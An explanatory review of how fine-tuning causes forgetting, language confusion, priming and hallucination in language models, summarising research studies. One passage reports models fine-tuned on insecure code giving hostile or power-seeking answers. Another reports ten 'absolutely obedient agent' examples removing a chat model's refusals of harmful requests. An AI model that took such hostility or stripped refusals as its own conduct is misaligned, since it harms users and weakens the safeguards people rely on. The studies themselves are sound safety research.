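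When the wrong script does appear, the right language is usually a close competitor. Zhang and colleagues looked at the points where a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, switched language. A token in the right language was among the three most probable 99.29% of the time, but the wrong one ranked first in 56.74% of cases, so greedy decoding would not have prevented most of the errors. They trace part of the problem to the last step of the computation. A token's logit is the product of two lengths and a measure of direction:

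zᵢ = ‖h‖ · ‖eᵢ‖ · cos(h, eᵢ)

Here h is the model's final activation vector and eᵢ is the stored vector for token i. Two token vectors at the same angle to h give different logits if their lengths differ. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors in the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from languages with little training data. Vector length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

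The layers just before this step are another part of the explanation. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) translates the activations of each layer of Llama 3 into next-token predictions. English tokens dominate the early and middle layers, whatever the language of the reply. The target language normally takes over in the final layers, but it doesn't when the model switches language by mistake. If mT5 worked in a similar way, English-only fine-tuning could have disrupted the choice of output language while leaving most of the model's knowledge of Russian or Thai in place. That would fit the readable mixed summaries, though none of these studies examined mT5's layers.

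Training a model in only one language can also make it answer in a third, which is neither the training language nor the language of the question. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports this effect after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. After unlearning with English data alone, Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese, whatever language the question was in. Llama 2, whose training was mostly in English, did not change language. One possible reason is that making English answers less likely makes answers in the model's next strongest language more likely, and for Qwen2 that language is Chinese.

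Fine-tuning can also make a model more consistent in which language it uses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to write out their reasoning in Greek. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model changed language 16.4 times per 100 sentences while reasoning about Greek questions, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss did so 9.7 times. Afterwards, neither switched at all, and both still reasoned in English about English questions. A Qwen model trained with an earlier recipe, which covered only one direction, also kept to English for English questions but no longer followed explicit instructions about which language to use, a loss that testing on English questions alone would not have revealed.

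## Old skills that return under a different prompt

After English fine-tuning, mT5 often answered in English even when the question and the passage were in another language. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) changed the language of the prompt to bring back an ability that fine-tuning on mostly English data seemed to have removed. In their account, a model's output depends on which task it infers from the prompt and how well it performs that task. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to infer the tasks in the new data, even when the prompt calls for an old one. An old skill can therefore disappear from the outputs even though the part of the network that performs it has hardly changed.

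### Two solutions to one regression problem

Kotha and colleagues first tested this idea on a problem whose best possible answer is known. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads pairs of inputs x and outputs y in its prompt, then predicts y for one more x. Each y equals w · x plus random noise, with the same hidden w throughout the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed while it reads, so it has to work out w from the examples, which is called in-context learning. In one version of the task, w comes from a small fixed set of values, and in the other it comes from a continuous distribution. In the experiment, x and w are lists of numbers, but a single number for each is enough to show the principle.

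The best estimate of w differs between the two sources. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give both formulas. For the fixed set, the best estimate is an average of the listed values, weighted by how well each fits the examples. For the continuous distribution, it is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples and pulls its slope slightly towards zero. A model trained on both kinds of prompt should combine the two:

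ŵ = g · ŵ_fixed + (1 − g) · ŵ_cont

g = α · p_fixed / (α · p_fixed + (1 − α) · p_cont)

Here α is the share of training prompts that come from the fixed set, and p_fixed and p_cont are the probability densities of the prompt's examples under each source. The weight g is therefore the probability that this prompt came from the fixed set.

Suppose the fixed set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, the continuous slopes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. The prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 2. The fixed-set estimate is 1, because a slope of −1 hardly fits the example. Ridge regression gives 2 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6. The example has a density of 0.054 under the fixed set and 0.072 under the continuous distribution. If half of the training prompts came from each source, g is 0.43 and the combined estimate is 1.34.

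Suppose the model is then fine-tuned only on prompts from the fixed set, and after some steps it behaves as if α were 0.95. For the same prompt, g rises to 0.93 and the estimate drops to 1.04. If the slope came from the continuous distribution, the model is now worse at the old task, even though it still has both solutions. The decline is greatest for ambiguous prompts. When the prompt contains four examples of x = 1 and y = 2 instead of one, g is only 0.08, even with α at 0.95.

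Changing the prompt can undo the shift. If we double y, the example becomes x = 1 and y = 4, and we halve the model's answer at the end to compensate. A slope of 1 or −1 fits the new example very poorly, so g falls to about 0.0002. The model estimates a slope of 3.2, which halves to 1.6, the old ridge solution. Kotha and colleagues call this conjugate prompting, in which the new prompt needs the same skill but looks less like the fine-tuning data. In their trained networks, scaling the outputs this way recovered some of the performance lost in fine-tuning.

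The model's estimate of 1.34 is a blend that neither solution would give alone. Training the model to minimise squared error favours this kind of averaging. A language model samples tokens, so it could instead follow one task in 43% of its outputs and the other in 57%.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

The formula describes an ideal predictor, and a trained transformer may not match it. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers only on finite sets of slopes, without fine-tuning. With up to about 64 regression tasks, the networks behaved like the fixed-set solution. With more, they moved towards ridge regression, and beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training brought them closer to it. They could then solve new tasks, but did slightly worse on their own training tasks than the fixed-set solution would have. So the weight a network gives to each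 solution depends on more than the proportions in its training data.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied transformers in three settings, including regression from examples. They described a transformer's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, based only on the training tasks, and a generalising one, based on the full distribution those tasks came from. The weights depend on each predictor's complexity and how well it explains the training data. With three free parameters, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

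This is good support for describing behaviour as a weighted average of two solutions, but it supports Kotha and colleagues only indirectly, because these weights change with the amount and variety of training, whereas g also changes from prompt to prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues did see one kind of forgetting, in which networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first generalised to new tasks, then lost this ability as training continued on the same data.

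### Learning from examples after instruction tuning

Kotha and colleagues then studied instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable replies. They compared models such as LLaMA with instruction-tuned versions such as Alpaca, using prompts in which the examples suggest one response and the last line, read as an instruction, suggests another. For example, a prompt might contain three questions, each followed by an exact copy, and then the question "What is the capital of France?" The model can either continue the pattern by copying the question or treat it as a request and answer "Paris".

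Instruction-tuned models continued the pattern less often than their base models did. Most of the instruction data was in English, so Kotha and colleagues translated the prompts into other languages, and the gap between base and tuned models shrank. Translating the prompts is like doubling y in the regression problem. The pattern to continue stays the same, but the prompt no longer looks like a typical instruction from the fine-tuning data.

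These prompts test which of two responses a model is more likely to give, and a model that answers "Paris" may still be able to copy a sentence. The result shows that fine-tuning shifts the choice of task, as the theory predicts, but not that this shift explains drops in performance on tests with only one sensible reading.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that question in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of tasks, mostly with LoRA, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks with and without five worked examples in the prompt. In Llama 2 7B, a sequence of classification tasks lowered the average score by 4.5 points without examples and by 19.6 with them. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, the score with examples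 fell from 59.0 to 24.2, about chance for a test with four options. Without examples, it fell only from 57.9 to 47.4. The tuned model therefore still had much of the knowledge the test needs, but the examples now misled it.

Jiang and colleagues used function vectors to see what had changed inside the models. They gave the original model worked examples of a task and found the ten attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) that most affected whether it answered correctly. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average activations, and it signals which task to perform. Adding the original model's HellaSwag vector to the fine-tuned models' activations raised their scores by 7.3 points on average. In another test, subtracting the vector of the latest training task raised a HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

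A single vector can hardly contain the skill of completing scenes, so the fine-tuned models must have kept part of that skill. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because Jiang and colleagues tried adding the vector at five layers and reported the best result. They also fine-tuned models with penalties that keep the function vectors stable. In the Llama 2 model, these penalties raised average scores with worked examples by 17.5 points across the training methods they tried. This fits the same explanation, although the penalties may also protect the skills themselves by keeping the network closer to its earlier state.

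One of their findings seems to contradict the regression example, but the two concern different kinds of similarity. Performance on a benchmark fell more when its function vector was less similar to that of the training task, while in the regression example the damage was greatest for prompts that looked like fine-tuning data. A prompt can resemble the new data in wording and format but need a different operation, and inferring the wrong task should do the most harm in that case. This is not settled, though. For tasks presented one after another within a single prompt, *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) derives that forgetting is greater when the later tasks are statistically similar to the earlier one. In that theory too, forgetting comes from a change in how much each task contributes to the prediction, not from a loss of information about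 the earlier task.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, asked whether instruction tuning adds abilities. They tuned 90 models and found that a tuned model's scores across tasks correlated significantly with those of its base model when the base model had worked examples in the prompt. This would follow if instruction tuning mainly changed how prompts draw on abilities learned in pretraining. But some tasks are harder for every model, which would produce a correlation even if tuning did add abilities.

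### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for old abilities inside the network at about the time Kotha and colleagues were recovering them through the prompt. They trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string from an artificial grammar. A label in front of each string indicated which letter to count. In one version of the pretraining data, 99.9% of the counting tasks were about a and 0.1% were about b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b. In some fine-tuning datasets, b always occurred exactly one more time than a, so a model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

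The models did use this shortcut. They counted b correctly only when the strings had the extra b, and their accuracy at counting a collapsed. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an unchanged ability. A model that counts the a's and then adds one, whatever the label, gets every old task wrong even though it still counts the a's correctly internally.

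To test this, they searched for the neurons whose removal most improved how well the model counted a's. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, one hundredth of the average rate in pretraining, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, and accuracy at the new task fell correspondingly. Removing so few neurons cannot plausibly teach a network to count, so the ability must still have been there. Linear probes could also recover the number of a's from the activations of the intermediate layers, much as they could before fine-tuning.

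Jain and colleagues found the same in models built with Tracr, which translates a hand-written program into transformer weights, so the original computation is known exactly. After fine-tuning at the low learning rate, these models still attended to the old letter.

The evidence for a wrapper was weaker at the higher learning rate, which was one tenth of the pretraining rate. The probes became less accurate when b had been rare in pretraining. In the Tracr models, attention moved away from the old letter, but only if the data offered no shortcut. The finding that fine-tuning leaves the old ability intact therefore applies to fine-tuning at low learning rates, which the paper presents as common in practice.

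The relearning results are also less uniform than the pruning results. Jain and colleagues retrained their models on the old task and compared them with a network that had learned to count b from the beginning and then learned to count a, which is the fairer kind of baseline for savings. When b had been common in pretraining, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. When b had been rare, it took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for the baseline, which also needed the higher learning rate. Relearning therefore took only about a third fewer steps in the case where pruning gave such clear evidence of a wrapper.

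A more realistic test used models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they taught twists to a model whose pretraining data had contained none. With one of the fine-tuning methods, the fine-tuned model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model had reached 56%, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, it had reached 69%, compared with 44%. With simpler filtering of the data, 44% of the stories still had a twist before any retraining, so that method had only partly hidden the old behaviour.

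Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. In that case, the difference between 56% and 31% is only four stories, nine against five, which is too few to prove much. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

The account of Kotha and colleagues and the wrapper finding have both held up as descriptions of a common early stage of forgetting. The function vector results link the two by showing that, in large models too, a small change to the internal signal for a task can restore some of an old skill. According to Luo and colleagues, other prompts can recover lost abilities during a period when the model's outputs have already adapted but its representations are still largely intact. Much longer fine-tuning can take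 a model beyond this period.

### Why a failed prompt proves little

Translating a prompt or doubling the outputs gives the model no information about how to do the task, so a skill that returns this way must have been stored in the model. A skill that returns when worked examples are added is weaker evidence of storage, since a model can learn a simple task from the examples.

A failed recovery does not prove that the skill is gone, because the change to the prompt may have been too small. In the regression example, suppose fine-tuning has gone so far that the model behaves as if only one prompt in ten million came from the continuous distribution. Doubling y no longer recovers the ridge solution, because g is still 0.99. Tripling y brings g down to almost zero and recovers the slope of 1.6, so the model still had the solution.

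The new prompt can also fail to reveal an old skill for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. If a model reads Hungarian badly, a Hungarian prompt will not reveal a skill it has in English, so researchers have to run the same translated test on the original model. A prompt that resembles the old data may also fail to bring back the old behaviour. In Luo and colleagues' grammar models, old patterns in the prompt did not bring back old outputs, even though the models could still use those patterns to predict what came next.

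## New material that appears in old contexts

Fine-tuning can put new material into answers where it does not belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a short invented text about hurricanes. The text ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

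In one answer, the model combined old and new material, writing that the colour of polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Sun and colleagues call this spread of new material "priming", a term from psychology for the influence of one experience on the response to a later, related one.

### One strange text at a time

To study priming, the researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write most of Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts. Each text contains one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword fall into 11 categories, from true facts, through dull stories, fantastical stories and false encyclopedia entries, to randomly shuffled words. Because the keyword stays the same while the text around it varies, the researchers could see which kinds of text make a model use the word in other contexts.

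They added each text on its own to ordinary training, which was either instruction tuning or further training on Wikipedia. The training program processed eight texts per step, and the Outlandish text replaced one of them for 20 steps in a row, or 40 with Wikipedia. Each set of conditions therefore took 1,320 separate training runs. After each run, the researchers measured the probability of the keyword in two kinds of context. One was the text the model had just learned, up to the keyword. The other was a set of unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". This gives two scores:

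memorisation score = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

priming score = average over the openings of P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)

A keyword can have a high priming score and still appear rarely. If the probability of "vermilion" after an opening rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, but the word still turns up only once in a thousand draws. Sun and colleagues therefore sampled continuations at a temperature of 1 and found that the keyword appeared more often when the score was higher. In many cases it replaced an answer the model had previously given with high certainty, such as grey for sand.

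To find a way to predict priming in advance, the researchers compared eight measurements, including the length of the text, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor was the probability that the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. When this was below about one in a thousand, the keyword tended to spread to other contexts, and when it was higher, there was very little priming. The pattern held for two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama with 7 billion.

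Even when a text appeared only once every 20 steps, the relationship between surprise and priming was already clear after three appearances among about 480 training texts. When the researchers added two strange texts on different themes to the same training run, each caused as much priming as it did alone. Priming was much weaker across themes, for example when the keyword was a colour and the opening was about a country. Surprise predicted priming much less well when they put the text in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

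### Two ways to limit the spread

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite the texts with "stepping stones", related words that prepare the reader for the keyword. One text claimed that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version first calls the banana bright red-orange, then says that vermilion is a more accurate description.

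The researchers applied this to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Some of this drop could be due to chance, because the highest scores in a noisy set tend to fall when measured again. But rewording the texts and spelling out the consequences of the claim both reduced priming less in PaLM 2, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

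The other remedy undoes part of the training instead of changing the text. After 20 steps, the researchers compared the weights with their earlier values, reset the 8% that had changed the most and kept the other changes. This lowered the median priming score by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. The models retained what they had learned from the new text, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

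When the researchers kept only the largest 15% of the changes in PaLM 2, both the new text and the priming remained. The largest changes are therefore sufficient but not necessary for storing the text, whereas most of the priming depends on them. Sun and colleagues discovered by accident that discarding the largest changes reduces priming, and they do not know why.

### A shared store of facts

New facts can also make a model wrong about old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain this with a simple model of memory in which all facts share one matrix, W. Each subject x has a key kₓ, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The logit of an answer is

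s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

A training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ

η is the step size, and ū is the average of all answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This change has rank one, which means that it is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row. For an old subject h, it changes the logit of answer y by

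η · u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) · (k_jᵀ k_h)

The last factor is the overlap between the new subject's key and the old one's. It plays the same role as K in the general formula for a training step, where K measures how strongly training on one input moves the logits for another. If the keys are at right angles, the overlap is zero and the step doesn't change the old fact.

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate this with Bergadena, an invented place whose name combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Suppose the model at first gives Bergadena a probability of 0.02 of being in Greece and 0.3 of being in Italy, the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the step size is 1. One step raises Greece's logit for Bergadena by 0.98 and lowers Italy's by 0.3. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, the same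 step raises Greece's logit for Milan by 0.69 and lowers Italy's by 0.21. If Italy's logit for Milan was initially 3 higher than Greece's, four steps of this size would put Greece first. With an overlap of 0.05, it would take 47 steps.

When a model learns many new facts with different answers, their effects on Milan partly cancel. In the theory, the size of what remains grows with √S, where S is the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with Milan. The probability of forgetting an old fact then depends on

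m / (η √(S/d))

Here m is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, and d is the number of entries in a key. The lower this ratio, the more likely the model is to forget the fact. A hundred times as many new facts would disturb the old fact about ten times as much, if their overlap with it stayed the same.

### Invented places and real ones

Kaplan and colleagues first established that new facts cause the loss. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 questions whose answers it knew and 8,000 whose answers it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned how to answer this kind of question, and its accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

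Accuracy fell more on facts that the model had originally recalled less reliably. It dropped from about 64% to 43% on facts that the model had answered correctly with some prompts but not others. The theory predicts this, because the correct answer for such a fact has only a small lead over other answers.

The loss might instead occur because the new facts use up storage space, or because training on unknown answers teaches the model to guess. To test these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names like Bergadena, and others had random identifiers like Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points and the identifiers by only about 4, although the model learned both sets completely. Neither lack of space nor a habit of guessing would explain this difference.

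They also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of the name-like places with tokens from identifiers. The table shows results for 10,000 new facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine between the keys of the invented places and those of real cities in the last layer, before fine-tuning.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on old facts, in points |
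|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence that similar subjects interfere, but the formula fits less well if these cosines are used to measure overlap. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so S is at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. For a million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45, S is at least 202,500. The formula would predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused less than half as much as the places did. Perhaps all subjects share part of their representation, which raises every cosine, and training on many facts cancels the changes in that shared part. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

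The answers mattered much less than the subjects. Replacing the real countries with invented names or random labels still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points when the subjects were name-like places, and by 4 points when they were identifiers. These figures measure accuracy, not how many of the wrong answers came from the new data. The Milan and Greece example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how often such a swap occurred.

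The network's representations of the old subjects also changed. In a middle layer, they moved by about 5% in the first epoch, whichever kind of place the model was learning. The change then stayed at that level with identifiers but grew to about 11% with name-like places. The theory does not cover this change, because it assumes that keys stay fixed. The change does not show that the old facts were gone, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some may have remained in the weights but become harder to recall. This kind of interference affects some facts more than others, whereas a later section describes a shift shared by all old facts.

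### Back to vermilion

The same theory offers a partial explanation of priming. The contexts "the feeling of joy is most often associated with the color" and "The color of the sand typically is" are both normally followed by a colour, so their keys probably overlap. A surprising keyword also needs a larger change before the model learns it. Suppose training raises only the logit of "vermilion" until the word's probability in the inserted text reaches one half. If that probability started at 0.1, the odds must increase by a factor of 9, but if it started at 0.00001, they must increase by a factor of about 100,000.

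With an overlap of 0.5, the logit rises half as much in the sand context, so the odds there are multiplied by the square root of these factors, about 3 in the first case and 316 in the second. The more surprising text therefore causes far more priming. However, in this calculation priming increases gradually with surprise, with no threshold near one in a thousand.

Sun and colleagues tested a similar explanation by checking whether the memorisation and priming scores rose together during the first five training steps. The scores rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, so a larger change to the learned text can't be the only reason surprising words spread. The researchers say the mechanism remains unknown.

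### Holding the predictions in place

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation, which uses an earlier copy of the model to limit how far its predictions move. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together, penalising the model whenever its token probabilities differed from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, instead of 15 with ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

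The penalty applied only to the training questions, but it also protected other facts. The theory explains this by overlap, since limiting the change for Bergadena also limits it for Milan. The likely alternatives to the right answer seem to matter most. In the experiment with 10,000 invented places, a penalty on only the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probability worked about as well as one on the whole vocabulary, while a penalty on 76 random tokens did not help.

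Methods that restrict changes to the weights did worse than self-distillation. LoRA, weight decay and two penalties for moving away from earlier weights each gave a final accuracy on old facts of between 80% and 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Training only the attention layers kept this accuracy at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. This method would suit a developer who wants to change only the form of the answers.

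The researchers also tried self-distillation on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts appear only in passing. Ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy in any of the runs, and self-distillation ended 1.7 points below it. Compared with the original model, ordinary fine-tuning lost only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test facts, so the harm may be small with more typical training data.

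### Insecure code and ordinary questions

A new way of behaving can also spread beyond the kind of request it was trained on. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. When the researchers then asked ordinary questions, some answers were hostile or expressed a wish for power, though most answers did not follow this pattern. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that hostile or power-seeking answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after seeing results, but 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance.

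An average of 20% could mean that the model always gives bad answers to one question in five, or that it gives bad answers to every question some of the time. Repeating the same question distinguishes these cases. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked each of 175 questions 20 times. They had another language model sort the answers into groups, separating two answers if no single speaker could sincerely give both. When they asked a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

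This is mixing across outputs, but with more than two patterns. When asked how it differed from a standard assistant, the fine-tuned model sometimes mentioned malware and once claimed to specialise in romantic stories. Many of its answers had what Graham and colleagues call a "coding flavor". General damage to the model may explain some of the inconsistency, since its score on a school mathematics test also fell by 16 points.

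Not every model changes its manner this way. Schreiber and Goldstein gave 240 sentence openings to 12 open models, comparing a copy of each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, gave significantly worse completions in both training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a decline in all four models it tested, but its two open models were also large, with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

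Schreiber and Goldstein also examined checkpoints from the seven training runs in which the wider change appeared. In one DeepSeek run, the model had acquired 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, while its other completions were still not significantly worse than those of the secure-code copy. After that, they deteriorated sharply. Across the seven runs, the last checkpoint without a significant difference came between steps 8 and 36. At that checkpoint, the models had on average 93% of their final skill at writing insecure code.

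The coding behaviour therefore came well before most of the wider change, but a few bad answers may have appeared earlier. The researchers scored completions from 0 to 10 and compared averages. If 1% of completions had fallen from 9 to 1, the average would have dropped by only 0.08. A drop that small could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 720 completions.

Adding unrelated, harmless examples to the fine-tuning data can limit the inconsistency. Graham and colleagues tested this on models they had fine-tuned to give politically slanted answers to economics questions. The added examples made these models as consistent as the original model, whereas changing the style of the slanted answers had no clear effect. The researchers ran only a few such trials and did not report one with insecure code.

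## Facts about invented people: lost in the first steps, restored by retraining on other old facts

Kaplan and colleagues had to test their model with questions to find out which real facts it had learned, because they had not chosen its pretraining data. Researchers can avoid this problem by pretraining a small model on biographies of invented people. They then know every fact in the pretraining data and can make sure the new data repeat none of them.

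### How the biographies work

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted this method from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023). Their program gives each person a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city of residence. It draws the attributes independently from fixed lists, such as 100 subjects and 500 companies, so the model cannot infer one fact from another. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order.

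Each attribute has 25 sentence templates, one of which produces "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". For each person, the program uses 20 templates in training and keeps five for testing, so a model that has only memorised whole sentences fails the test. The name and the kind of attribute always come before the answer, so the researchers can test a fact by measuring the probability of "Statistics" after "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in", without first teaching the model to answer questions.

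The lists also determine the lowest loss a model can reach without knowing anything about individual people. With 100 equally common subjects, the best it can do is give each a probability of 0.01, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. A lower loss means the model knows something about particular people.

### A collapse before any learning

Zucchet and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 44 million parameters on facts about 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on facts about between 1,000 and 16,000 new ones. Its recall of facts about the old people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned almost nothing about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model eventually learned the new facts, but this took much longer.

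The researchers link the slow start to overconfidence. As soon as a model learns facts about people in pretraining, it begins to give confident wrong answers about people it has never seen. Fine-tuning has to correct these answers first, and while it does, the model gets worse at recalling the old facts.

Fine-tuning on familiar people did not cause a sudden collapse. In another run, the researchers pretrained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model knew about half of the facts about the rarer people, and fine-tuning on those people alone raised that share to nearly 70%. Changing how often people appear is therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

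During the collapse, the loss on old facts rose close to that of a model with no information about the people, but the model still got some of the facts right. This is possible because confident errors add a lot to the average loss. Suppose a model gives the right degree subject a probability of 0.9 for 30% of people and 0.001 for the others. Its average loss is 4.87, which is higher than that of a model with no information, although it still answers correctly for the 30%.

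Zucchet and colleagues also mixed old biographies into the fine-tuning data for 4,000 new people, which helped the model regain old facts later. They write in one place that this softened the initial fall and in another that it did not, so any early benefit was probably small. Even in the lightest mixture, a third of the biographies were old, because the old data covered 16 times as many people as the new data and each of them appeared 1/32 as often as a new person.

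### Where the damage might be

When a model of this kind recalls a fact about a person, an early attention layer first combines the parts of the name. Feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, then supply the stored facts about that person, and a late attention layer passes on the attribute needed to complete the sentence. If fine-tuning disrupted only the attention layers, the facts would still be stored, but the model could not find or use them.

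Zucchet and colleagues found that the model's attention to the name at the relevant points hardly changed during fine-tuning. They also trained a small network with no attention layers on 8,192 pairs, each linking a random key to one of 30 answers. Training it on new pairs then caused the same kind of early collapse. They concluded that learning about new people mainly corrupts the associations in the feed-forward layers.

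The small network shows that a collapse like this can happen without attention, but it does not show that the facts are gone. The attention measurements do not show this either, because they record where the model attends and not what information it passes on. Zucchet and colleagues describe much of the old knowledge as erased, but their main evidence is what the model still predicted, so the facts may only have been hidden.

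### Old answers that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested whether a model still held facts it seemed to have forgotten. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained it on questions about them, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This second stage taught the model to answer questions but gave it no new facts. Finally, they trained it on the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people, whose facts it had to learn from the answers.

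Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps. The researchers then took checkpoints from throughout the run, trained a copy of each for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly all the test questions right, and even the copy from the end of training got 96%.

This retraining could not have taught the model the answers again, because one person's degree subject can't be inferred from another's. In this dataset, the city where someone works can be inferred from their employer, but one attribute in six cannot explain a score of 96%. The facts must have survived in the weights. Still, recovering them took a lot of retraining, because half of the old data is well over 100,000 questions.

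The fall and the recovery are measured differently. The 10% is the average probability of the first token of the right answer, while the recovery figures count only fully correct answers. But the model also got only 11% of the old answers fully right at the end of ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison with 96% holds.

When Zheng and colleagues made the learning rate ten times smaller, the fall still happened, after about 1,000 steps instead of 200, so it was not just a disturbance from large first steps. There was little forgetting with only 20 or 200 new people per task, which agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' findings.

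Zheng and colleagues used ten examples to recover a model's refusals, rather than its knowledge of facts. They first trained a Llama 2 chat model on ten harmless examples in which it plays an "absolutely obedient agent". Afterwards it complied with 99.8% of harmful test requests, up from none. Training it on ten more examples, which showed the original model refusing requests, reduced this to 0.77%.

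This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the biographies. Refusing is a single general response, so ten examples might teach it to a model that had never learned it. The test also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. One of the ten training examples even shows the model refusing to explain how to evict a tenant legally.

### Knowledge and "task alignment"

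Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They describe performance as the sum of "underlying knowledge" and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. It can't literally be a sum, because a model that knows every fact but can't apply any of them gets no answers right. Their more precise, formal definition is that a model has retained its old knowledge if further training on data that share no facts with the old task brings its loss on that task back to the earlier level.

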